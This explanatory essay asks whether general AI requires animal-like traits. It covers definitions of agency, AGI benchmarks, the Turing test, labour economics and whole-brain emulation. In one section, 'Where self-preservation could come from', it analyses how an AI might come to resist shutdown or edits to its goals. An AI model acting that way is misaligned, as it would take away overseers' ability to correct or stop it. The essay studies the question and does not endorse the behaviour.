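# Can general-purpose AI be built without animal-like or life-like properties?

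## Intelligence, agency and life: what the question asks

General-purpose AI is software that can handle many kinds of cognitive task, including tasks its builders did not have in mind. Before computers, the only known general intelligence was that of living animals, which also have bodies, feel hunger and fear, pursue their own goals and avoid danger. Researchers in AI, biology and philosophy disagree about whether a generally capable machine needs any of these life-like properties, and whether it would acquire some of them even if it didn't need them.

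A rat learns where the food is, remembers which food made it ill, and works out a new route when something blocks the old one. If it did none of this, it would starve or be eaten. A chatbot can find the error in a proof, translate a lease and repair a page of code, but it computes only when somebody sends it a request, and a week without requests does it no harm. Its abilities serve its users rather than its own survival, which suggests that a system can be generally capable without working to keep itself alive. It is much less clear whether this will remain true as machines grow more capable.

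### Traits that animals combine

The rat combines several properties that arguments about AI often conflate. General capability is breadth of competence, which a pocket calculator lacks despite being superhuman at arithmetic. Agency is acting on the world to reach goals. Self-preservation behaviour is acting to avoid shutdown, replacement or change, whatever causes the behaviour and whether or not the system feels anything. Self-maintenance is the upkeep of one's own working parts, which living things do by feeding, healing and replacing cells. Innate drives are wants that an animal has before it learns anything, such as thirst. The last property is having a body.

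Familiar things have some of these properties without the others. An oak maintains itself for centuries but solves very few problems. A computer worm that reinstalls itself after deletion shows self-preservation behaviour, although it has no drives, no metabolism and almost no intelligence. A honeybee that stings a mammal to drive it away from the hive is pursuing a goal but not preserving itself, since it usually dies from the sting. A robot vacuum cleaner has a body but no metabolism.

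Of these properties, a body is perhaps the least likely to be necessary. Morris and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine definitions and case studies of general machine intelligence and concluded, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), that the ability to interact physically makes a system more general but is not required for generality.

A further question is whether the system is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) notes that philosophers have not settled whether agency requires consciousness. But the definitions of capability, agency and self-preservation behaviour given above do not depend on whether the system is conscious. For example, an engineer can record whether a program blocks its own shutdown without knowing whether it feels anything.

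### How language models learn

The chatbot is a large language model. Its core is a neural network, a formula with a very large number of adjustable values. The network takes in text and outputs a probability for each word (strictly, each fragment of a word) that might come next.

The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the training software takes a passage written by a person, hides the continuation, and has the network assign a probability to each possible next word. The software then adjusts the network's values so that the word the writer used becomes slightly more probable. If the passage runs "she put the kettle on and made a pot of" and the network gave "tea" a probability of 0.4, the adjustment raises that figure a little and lowers the combined probability of all other words. The software repeats this over a very large body of mostly human writing. Predicting the next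 word of a chemistry lecture or a detective story well depends on grammar, facts and some grasp of how people argue, so the network picks up a fair amount of all three. To write, the network produces one word, adds it to the text and runs again.

Pretraining produces a system that imitates human writing but is awkward to use. It may continue a question with an answer, or with five more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further, partly on sample answers and partly by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. The system tries something and receives a score, called the reward, and the software makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The score may come from people who rate answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe predicting how cut-off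 texts continue and giving answers that human raters like as the two main driving forces of learning in current general-purpose systems.

For tasks with many steps, reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise the expected total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. At a discount of 0.9 per step, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts for about 0.35 now. This training can favour a move that brings no immediate reward but makes later rewards possible. Unlike pretraining, which favours resemblance to what people wrote, reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, whether or not a person would have done it that way.

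Developers enable a chatbot to carry out tasks by adding a scaffold, ordinary code that controls when the model is called and what happens to its output. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the model's next input, and this repeats until the job is finished or the budget runs out.

### Three parts of agency

Arguments about dangerous AI depend mostly on agency, a word that is hard to define. In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues split it into three parts, each a matter of degree: goal-directedness, affordances and intelligence. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when the two are otherwise alike. Its affordances are the actions available to it. Intelligence is knowledge plus the ability to learn and reason. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent and have many goals, but has no affordances.

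They define goal-directedness narrowly, as having a preference that the data did not determine. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs has no goal on this account if training simply fits its probabilities to the examples, because the data determine the answer. If a programmer arbitrarily makes one class count double, the program now has a preference. By the same reasoning, a language model straight out of pretraining is not goal-directed, because it only fits its probabilities to human text. Further training on instructions and human ratings typically makes it goal-directed. A scaffold can also get goal-directed behaviour out of the pretrained model by stating a goal in the input. The output is then roughly what a person with that goal would have written.

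The account gives these results for four familiar cases:

| System | Goal-directedness | Affordances | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | One target temperature, which the householder sets | Heating on or off | Almost none; it learns nothing |
| Chess program | Ranks a win above a loss | Legal moves on one board | Superhuman at chess, nil elsewhere |
| Chatbot | None from pretraining alone, some after reinforcement learning; the user supplies most particular goals | Text for a reader; far more if a scaffold lets it browse or run code | Very broad knowledge, uneven reasoning |
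| Dog | Many standing goals, among them food, company and safety | Legs, jaws, voice | Learns throughout life, over a small range of matters |

The chatbot has far broader knowledge than the dog but ranks below it on goals. The comparison has no column for being alive. The dog is the only one of the four that eats or heals, yet the account can describe its agency without mentioning either fact. If that is right, a builder could add agency to a machine, or withhold it, without addressing whether the machine is alive.

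Other writers define agency more broadly or more strictly. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) describes some approaches in AI that count thermostats as full agents, and some in biology that equate agency with self-maintenance. On one biological account, even a traumatic memory that persists despite a person's efforts against it is an agent. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) uses a strict definition, which requires an intention of one's own, a moment of conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. It concludes that AI systems have no meaningful agency because people set their purposes from outside. A dog might well fail to meet this definition too. The definition is reasonable for a court of law but less useful for predicting what a system will do.

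Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) include generality among the components of agency, along with autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts their definition. Under this definition, a more general system is more of an agent, other things being equal, which makes it hard even to ask whether a machine could be general without being an agent. The three-part account keeps that question open, although it also includes intelligence as a component of agency, so a more intelligent system with the same goals and tools counts as more agentic.

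Autonomy is also different from agency. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a designer intends an agent to operate without user involvement. A coding assistant that can rewrite a whole file system but must ask permission before each change has a lot of agency but little autonomy, and its developer could quickly change that balance.

How much agency existing systems have is partly an empirical question. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds evidence for agency in narrow domains, mainly programming and other technical work, and describes any extension of that finding to dangerous domains as an inference. These conclusions rest on three studies from 2025, so they apply better to that year's models than to later ones.

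### Where self-preservation could come from

Self-preservation behaviour has at least three possible sources. Evolution can build in a drive for it, because animals that avoided death left more offspring. A system can pursue it as an instrumental goal, a means to another goal, because a machine that is switched off cannot finish its task. A language model can also acquire it by imitating the writing of people, most of whom wanted to stay alive. Bengio and colleagues add that somebody might install it on purpose, because they would be glad to see AI replace humanity or, more innocently, because they want a machine that feels more like a companion.

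It is unclear what exactly the machine would be preserving. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind, points out that an operator can halt a digital system for any length of time, copy it exactly, memories included, and restore it from a backup. An animal cannot be restarted once it dies. If what matters is that some copy continues, a program with a spare copy has much less reason to resist a shutdown. It might still have strong reason to resist an edit to its goals, and Bengio and colleagues suggest that the "self" being preserved could be a set of goals rather than any particular running copy.

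### Whether general intelligence includes autonomy

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI usually means a machine with roughly human breadth of ability, but *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, points out that neither man specified a definition or a test. Existing definitions differ a good deal over autonomy.

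Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, collects several definitions of intelligence. One, from Legg and Hutter (2007), defines it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Genewein and colleagues explain that the formal version averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could in principle pose, giving simpler tasks more weight. The definition therefore includes an agent and goals, but each task comes with its own reward, so an agent could score very well without ever choosing a goal for itself.

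*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, 2026), an essay in *Nature*, argues that current language models have general intelligence under its common informal definition, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. The essay concedes that language models do not form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user triggers a task, but it replies that "intelligence does not require autonomy" (passage reproduced in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). It compares the models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers only when consulted. On this view, autonomy matters for moral responsibility but is not part of intelligence. The essay also argues that intelligence does not require a body, because people would call an alien intelligent if they knew it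 only by radio.

In the replies on Daily Nous, Will Conner thought it plausible that general intelligence must include forming new goals in novel situations and pursuing them adaptively. If so, language models fall short, and the Oracle comparison is a bare assertion of the opposite. His criticism of the argument is fair, but his own premise is no better supported, and he says he is no expert. Daniel Story, also replying there, noticed that the essay defines AGI by what humans can do and then accuses anyone who requires motor control of bias towards humans. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises a similar shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

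The Oracle example shows that people would be willing to call a system intelligent if it only answered questions, but not that engineers can build a very capable system of this kind without giving it goals along the way. Answering a hard question may require a long plan.

Other critics object to the evidence, which is mostly behavioural. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that the essay changes the meaning of AGI from flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations to performance on tests. They cite an experiment in which language models often matched people's verdicts on the reliability of news sources but used different criteria and stayed confident where people hedged.

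The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues on Daily Nous that a big enough look-up table could give every right answer, but nobody would call it intelligent. He thinks inferring intelligence from clever behaviour would be much more plausible if the behaviour came from a living thing, even a silicon-based alien, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as humans did. His argument treats life as evidence of intelligence rather than a requirement for it, and people might not need that evidence if they understood a machine's workings well enough.

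In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) supply the kind of argument Conner wanted. A truly general AI, they say in a line Calderonio quotes, would have to "identify and refine its goals autonomously". An "affordance", in their terms, is an opportunity that the surroundings offer, such as using a brick as a doorstop, a weight or a weapon. They argue that nobody can list all such uses in advance, so no algorithm can handle them. They conclude that only organisms can exploit new ones, and that AI research in its current algorithmic form cannot achieve AGI.

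The step from "nobody can write the list" to "no algorithm can find the next item" is doubtful, because a program that learns does not work from a list. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without written instructions, so the player has to work out both the aim and the moves. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on it in the standard set-up, and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Roli and his co-authors could fairly answer that a designer gave each puzzle its aim, and that the model found that aim rather than one of its own.

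Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that living systems can set their own goals because they are autopoietic, which means that they continually manufacture themselves. An algorithm does not make itself, so on his account it has no goals of its own. If he is right, autonomy requires life, and any definition of AGI that includes autonomy rules out lifeless AGI from the start.

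The definition of general intelligence can just as easily include doing what somebody else asks. *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) describes artificial general intelligence as "work on command". A hospital that wants scans read, or a firm that wants its accounts checked, is asking for that sort of generality and would probably consider intrinsic goals a defect in a machine.

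## The Turing test and the habit of measuring machines against people

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing avoided defining intelligence by replacing the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to deserve discussion, with a parlour game. A man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. In what most people now call the Turing test, the judge only has to tell a machine from a person.

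The interrogator in the Turing test communicates with the machine by typing, so the machine's body does not affect the result. Turing saw no point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh, and he did not want to penalise it for losing a beauty competition, just as he would not penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The machine does not need drives or a wish to live either, but it must be able to talk as though it had a body and a life, because the interrogator may ask about its hair, its childhood or whether it is afraid to die. A machine with no life-like properties could therefore pass if it described them convincingly.

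A good player must also hide some of its abilities. One of Turing's sample questions asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The reply, given after about thirty seconds, is 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not say whether he intended the error, but a machine that gave the right answer at once would reveal that it was a machine. He also considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play well. The game could therefore provide evidence for thinking but not against it.

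Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind, report that modern language models pass some versions of the test. They conclude that the test is not sufficient to establish general intelligence, and that in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, call claims that machines have passed the test laughable, but they also reject it as a criterion of intelligence and doubt that Turing meant it as one.

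Turing used people as a measure for machines, and many of his successors also made matching people the goal. Dietrich and colleagues list examples, including Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver, which its 1961 report described as a program that simulates human thought. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson later said the field should aim to build machines that could do every job people are paid to do. A measure does not have to be a goal, since engineers rate engines in horsepower without trying to build a horse, but AI researchers have mostly treated people as both.

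### What current definitions of AGI count

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to two people who came up with it independently. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and Shane Legg proposed it in 2001. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term caught on among researchers who thought projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue had narrowed the field. They wanted to return to broadly capable, humanlike machines.

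OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Apart from the word "autonomous", this definition counts only results at work. Morris and colleagues point out that it leaves out abilities without a clear price, such as some artistic creativity and emotional intelligence. It also seems to require somebody to deploy the system, so a law against AI doctors could stop a capable machine from qualifying. Which work is valuable also changes over time. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson notes in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that 60 per cent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

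Morris and colleagues prefer a scale with six levels, from 0 for ordinary software such as a calculator to 5 for a system that outperforms everybody. Most of the levels between are based on percentiles of skilled adults. "Competent" means at least as good as the median, "Expert" the 90th percentile and "Exceptional" the 99th. Each task has its own comparison group of people with the relevant skill, so examiners would compare a machine's English prose only with that of literate, fluent adults. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023 the paper put ChatGPT at level 1, "Emerging", although it was already competent at short essays and simple code.

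This scale leaves out physical tasks, consciousness and how a system gets its results. It also doesn't include an actual test, since, as Scientific American observes, the paper doesn't name the tasks or say how many a system must perform to count as general rather than narrow. *Defining AI Agents* reports criticism from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who object to that two-way split and propose five grades of breadth.

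Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, do specify tasks. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the leading account of how human mental abilities fit together. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and looking for those on which scores rise and fall together. As *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes it, the theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten broad abilities and give each a maximum of 10 points, with these results for two OpenAI models:

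| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero on storing memories, so neither could reliably learn something one day and use it the next. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that very long inputs hide this weakness without fixing it, since they let a user supply the whole history again. Both models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems.

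The total also depends on how one combines the parts. With simple addition, a high score in mathematics can make up for having no lasting memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* objects that in people an extreme deficit in one area usually impairs the whole, and it compares totals under different rules for combining scores. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because one of its scores is zero.

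Although this definition follows human psychology closely, it leaves out the most obviously animal parts. The human theory, in the version listed in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), has sixteen broad abilities, including smell, touch and bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical abilities because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. They also leave out economic value, and none of their ten abilities is a capacity to want things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) infers that autonomous agency falls outside the definition, but criticizes it for not specifying whether performing when prompted is enough.

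Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose a different set of ten faculties, among them attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking. Examiners would give the same tasks to the machine and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report what percentage of the sample the machine beats on each faculty. Equal conditions are hard to arrange. If the machine can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures what it remembers, and a person would need the same access for a fair comparison.

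"Human level" can describe very different results, depending on which people the examiners choose for comparison. A program that translates Portuguese better than the median British adult has achieved very little, since most British adults cannot speak Portuguese, but matching the median professional translator would be impressive.

### Why researchers imitate people

One reason researchers measure machines against people is that humans are, as Hendrycks and colleagues put it, "the only existing example of general intelligence". Brynjolfsson describes a practical version of this reasoning, in which a professor who needs a project for a graduate student can choose something people already do, knowing that it is possible and useful. He offers this as an insider's observation, without a survey. The human example shows that general intelligence can exist in an animal that eats, feels fear and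 grows up among other people, but not which of those features the intelligence depends on, or that a different design would fail.

Researchers also have a century of human tests to draw on, which Hendrycks and colleagues give as a reason for their method. But these tests rely on abilities going together as they do in people. A bar exam can be fairly short because a person who passes it can almost certainly also follow a conversation and remember a client's name the next day. Melanie Mitchell warns in Scientific American that a machine with the same score may lack the abilities that usually go with it, and that such exams do not distinguish flexible ability from repetition of training data. GPT-5's scores of 10 for mathematics and 0 for storing memories would be bizarre in a person. Burnell and colleagues find that good tests are also scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social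 cognition.

The wish to replace paid labour is just as well documented. Nilsson made it the aim of the field, and OpenAI's charter includes it in the definition of success. Brynjolfsson notes that labour is the largest item in almost every company's budget. But a job is usually a bundle of tasks. He counts 27 in a radiologist's job, including reading mammograms and comforting worried patients. In 2018 he and two colleagues examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. That result predates modern chatbots and may well need revision. Even so, a firm that wants one task done cheaply has no obvious use for a complete artificial person.

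Some early researchers tried to understand people by imitating them, as with the General Problem Solver. Dietrich and colleagues object that nobody can copy an extraordinarily complex system without first knowing how it works. They add that today's neural networks use very simplified neurons, and that there is no convincing evidence that brains learn by the same error-correction method. A network may therefore solve a problem without showing how people solve it. This warning is fair, but they go too far in expecting such systems to reveal nothing interesting about human thought. A machine that mastered chess without emotions would at least show that mastering chess does not require them.

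Plentiful human data may be another motive, but this is conjecture, since neither Dietrich and colleagues nor Brynjolfsson lists it among their reasons. Data certainly affect performance, and Hendrycks and colleagues observe that models do best where training material is vast, as in general knowledge and writing. Their developers may have used human text simply because it was available, without particularly wanting to make something humanlike. In chess, human examples turned out to be unnecessary. Brynjolfsson quotes the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, who attributes AlphaZero's superiority to its not having learned from humans.

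Developers may imitate people because humanlike machines are easier to use, but this too is conjecture. It is plausible, since anyone who can type a sentence can use a chatbot. That ease of use is a reason to give a machine ordinary language, which it can have without drives or a self. Dietrich and colleagues would go further and build AI systems that can act as team members, understand what their human teammates know and ask for help when they need it. Their proposal is about what AI should become, so it isn't evidence about what users find easy.

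They also discuss two less practical motives, curiosity and a wish for company in the universe. They consider curiosity well documented, but only suspect that the wish for company has influenced research. They reject both motives on moral grounds, because a machine with a human-like psychology could suffer and would probably fear death. Whether that danger arises depends on how much human psychology general intelligence needs, which they say nobody knows.

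### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson objects to building machines that imitate people mainly because of what it could do to workers' power. A machine that does a worker's job lets the employer manage without the worker, whose wages and political influence then fall, but a machine that lets the worker do something new makes the worker more valuable. An employer will pay more for someone with a bulldozer than for someone with a shovel. If AI mostly replaced people, wealth and then political power would collect among the owners of the machines, and the majority would be caught in what he calls the Turing Trap, with no way to change the arrangement.

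He thinks several groups push in this direction. Researchers like to reproduce human abilities, and managers find it easy to swap a machine into an existing process. American tax law also encourages this. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37 per cent on income from labour but 20 per cent on long-term capital gains.

He also argues that imitation wastes opportunities. He imagines that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had automated every job of his time. Machines would have herded the sheep, made the pots and chanted over the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but their health and living standards would have been far below modern ones, because most of the value created since has come from goods and services that did not exist in ancient Greece.

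The argument is weakest where it links resembling people to replacing them. Automatic telephone exchanges looked and worked nothing like human operators, yet they put operators out of work. A translation program closely imitates a human skill, but it can let a shopkeeper serve customers she would otherwise have turned away. Brynjolfsson concedes that most technologies both replace and extend workers, and that the balance depends on how people use them. He therefore recommends changes to taxes and training rather than trying to say which designs are acceptable. His story about Daedalus also assumes that the Greeks would have invented nothing with their free time.

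His point about incentives holds despite these objections. If researchers are rewarded only for matching human abilities, they have less reason to build machines that do what no person can, and he wants new benchmarks to reward such machines. Yet in 2025 he co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard. The two positions don't necessarily conflict, since the paper proposes a measure of human-level ability, not of economic value.

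### Aircraft and birds

Critics of imitation often compare AI with early aviation. The AI researchers Kenneth Ford and Patrick Hayes made the comparison in the 1990s, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use it in their standard textbook on AI. Inventors eventually achieved flight by studying how air behaves, after attempts to copy flapping wings had failed. On this view, AI researchers should not try to build a machine that people would mistake for a person, just as aeronautical engineers do not try to build one that birds would mistake for a bird.

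The engineers could ignore the pigeon because they knew what a wing had to do. Lift, the upward force on a wing, is

L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the area of the wing and C a number that depends on its shape and its angle to the airflow. Doubling the area doubles the lift, and doubling the speed quadruples it. In 1901 the Wright brothers built a small wind tunnel and measured the performance of a large number of model wings. Feathers and muscles do not appear in the formula, which applies to a gull as well as to an airliner, so a designer could leave them out with confidence.

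Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that general intelligence does not strictly require brain-like processes, because the network design behind language models succeeded without learning as humans do.

But there is no agreed formula for general intelligence, so it is hard to tell which human traits are essential to it and which are incidental. Emotion might be either, and so might having a body. Burnell and colleagues even list forgetting, which looks like a defect, as a useful ability, because a mind needs to discard outdated information. Melanie Mitchell, in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024), reports that many AI practitioners hold starkly different views of intelligence from researchers who study human and animal minds. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that the debate about general intelligence in AI has largely ignored the literature on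 human testing.

Some psychologists doubt that general intelligence is a single thing. Alison Gopnik of Berkeley tells Scientific American that it does not exist, "artificial or natural", because different abilities compete. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, but this flexibility also makes them poor long-term planners. If she is right, a theory of general intelligence would have to explain many different abilities, as a theory of sporting ability would, rather than a single phenomenon such as lift.

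The comparison also oversimplifies the history of aviation. The Wrights learned how to keep an aircraft level partly by watching birds twist their wingtips, and they relied more on measurements than on a finished theory of lift. AI engineers can also make progress by experiment, as they have with language models. But the Wrights had clearer tests of success, because they could measure lift on a balance and anyone could see whether the aircraft had left the ground.

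### The difficulty of finding another measure

*Beyond the Imitation Game*, its authors' summary of a paper in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, argues that comparing machines with people will eventually stop being a useful way to assess them. Training data cannot prepare a system for everything, so a general intelligence would have to explore and revise how it processes what it finds. In doing so, it might form its own goals, which could drift away from human ones. Its resemblance to people would then reveal little about it.

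If that is correct, generality brings at least one life-like property. However, exploration may not lead to independent goals, since a machine can explore on somebody else's behalf, as a robot prospecting for copper would. The summary also describes current models as record-keepers that cannot explore, which is too simple for a model that can try things out through a scaffold.

Other critics object to AGI as a goal, however one measures it. In *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, Hendrix (2025) interviews three researchers whose paper urges the field to give up that goal. One of them, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, says the term creates an "illusion of consensus" in which people appear to agree on an aim that nobody has specified, and useful work on, for example, assistive technology gets less attention. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, another co-author,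 argues that any idea of intelligence includes a judgement about which abilities are desirable. If so, disagreements about AGI are partly about what people want, and better tests cannot settle that part.

Critics find it much harder to say what should replace the human measure. *Beyond the Imitation Game* defines general intelligence as "uniformity of empirical success" across a broad range of complex problems, but it offers no test, and somebody would have to choose the problems. Legg and Hutter's formal definition avoids that choice by including every task a computer could pose. But nobody can run infinitely many tasks, so somebody would still have to choose a sample. Morris and colleagues would choose tasks that people value. That standard still depends on what people want, but a machine could meet it using methods entirely unlike a person's.

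A machine's percentile among humans is meaningless for abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues mention two such abilities, perception by LiDAR, which maps surroundings with laser pulses, and the direct generation of images. They leave the problem of how to measure these to later versions of their framework.

Researchers can often measure a machine's performance on a single task without comparing it to a person, for example by checking a weather forecast against the weather. General intelligence is harder to measure because it covers many tasks. Horsepower began as a comparison with an animal, but engineers could use it without reference to horses once James Watt fixed it at 33,000 foot-pounds of work a minute. General intelligence has no equivalent unit, because nobody has found an agreed way to weigh skill at forecasting rain against skill at comforting a child.

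## Copying the brain, in whole or in part

An engineer who doesn't know which features of the brain produce intelligence could try to copy all of them. Whole-brain emulation is the proposal to model a particular brain on a computer in enough detail that the model behaves as that brain would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out how researchers might do it. Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the company Numenta, would copy only the principles of the part of the brain that he thinks does the reasoning, and leave out the parts that he thinks produce drives and emotions.

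### The steps of a whole-brain emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does, whereas an emulation also reproduces the internal process behind it. Suppose that a brain is in state x(t) at time t, that a rule f produces the next state from the present one and the inputs I, and that a rule g turns the state into outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

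A simulation has to give nearly the same outputs for the same inputs. An emulation must also have the same f, apart from a relabelling of the states.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if someone asked it about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

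To make an emulation, technicians would first preserve the brain with chemicals, embed it in resin and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. This destroys the brain, so the animal or person must already be dead. An electron microscope photographs every slice, and software traces each nerve fibre across the slices to rebuild the shape of each cell. People check the result, because the software sometimes fuses two neurons or loses track of a fibre. The finished map, a connectome, lists the neurons and the synapses, the contacts through which neurons pass signals.

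Modellers next have to specify the properties of the cells and synapses, such as how much input makes a neuron fire. They can estimate some of these from the scan and others from recordings of living brains. A computer then runs the model with a simulated body for it to move and simulated surroundings for it to sense. Finally, researchers compare the model's activity and behaviour with the original's, including in situations they did not use to build the model.

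Copying a brain would not require understanding how intelligence works. Sandberg and Bostrom think it would be enough to know the brain's parts and the local rules by which they affect one another, because the behaviour of the whole would follow. They do expect researchers to need some understanding, if only to decide which details to record.

They also assume that the brain has a cut-off, a level of detail below which events make no difference to behaviour. For example, an emulator can reproduce an old computer's logic without modelling the currents in its chips. Turbulent water has no such cut-off, and Sandberg and Bostrom concede that if the brain has none either, whole-brain emulation is not feasible. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop that led to the roadmap, most participants put the cut-off between the firing of individual neurons and the chemistry inside them. Zanichelli and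 colleagues still list the necessary level of detail as an open question.

### How far researchers have got

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fruit fly's. The table gives the state of the work in 2025, mostly from Zanichelli and colleagues:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest recordings of single cells | Computer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten complete maps | About half of the neurons at once | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
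| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete maps of the brain | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole-brain models that predict some feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | About a million neurons | Large simulations with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | About a cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | Small samples from patients | Tests of computing capacity |

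Brain maps are becoming much cheaper. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimated that a full mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and that checking it by hand would cost $7–21 billion. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report, argues that about five years and $100 million could now be enough. He credits a polymer that swells brain tissue to twenty times its size, protein labels that give neurons different colours, and better tracing software. He thinks a human brain emulation is likely within a few decades. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar date, but one of the institute's scientists also worked on the 2025 report, so the two forecasts are not independent.

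Recording a brain's activity is harder to speed up than mapping its structure, because researchers can spend years slicing dead tissue but have to record living neurons as they fire. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording at single-cell resolution to remain extremely difficult in mammals for the foreseeable future.

Large simulations can also be much less specific than their size suggests. In 2025 the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions ran a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses on the Fugaku supercomputer, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*. They built it from databases of cell types and connections, so it represents mouse cortex in general and doesn't contain any particular mouse's memories. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin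 of human* (2026) describes a project that would train a model on brain data that scientists plan to collect over five years. Such a model could predict brain activity very well and still be a simulation rather than an emulation, in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense.

### Why a wiring map does not give behaviour

Researchers published the wiring diagram, or connectome, of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but the online guide to the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 acknowledges a common complaint that there is "still no convincing digital worm". A connectome records which neurons touch and how often, but not how strong each signal is, how the contacts change with learning, or how chemicals released by some neurons alter the behaviour of many others.

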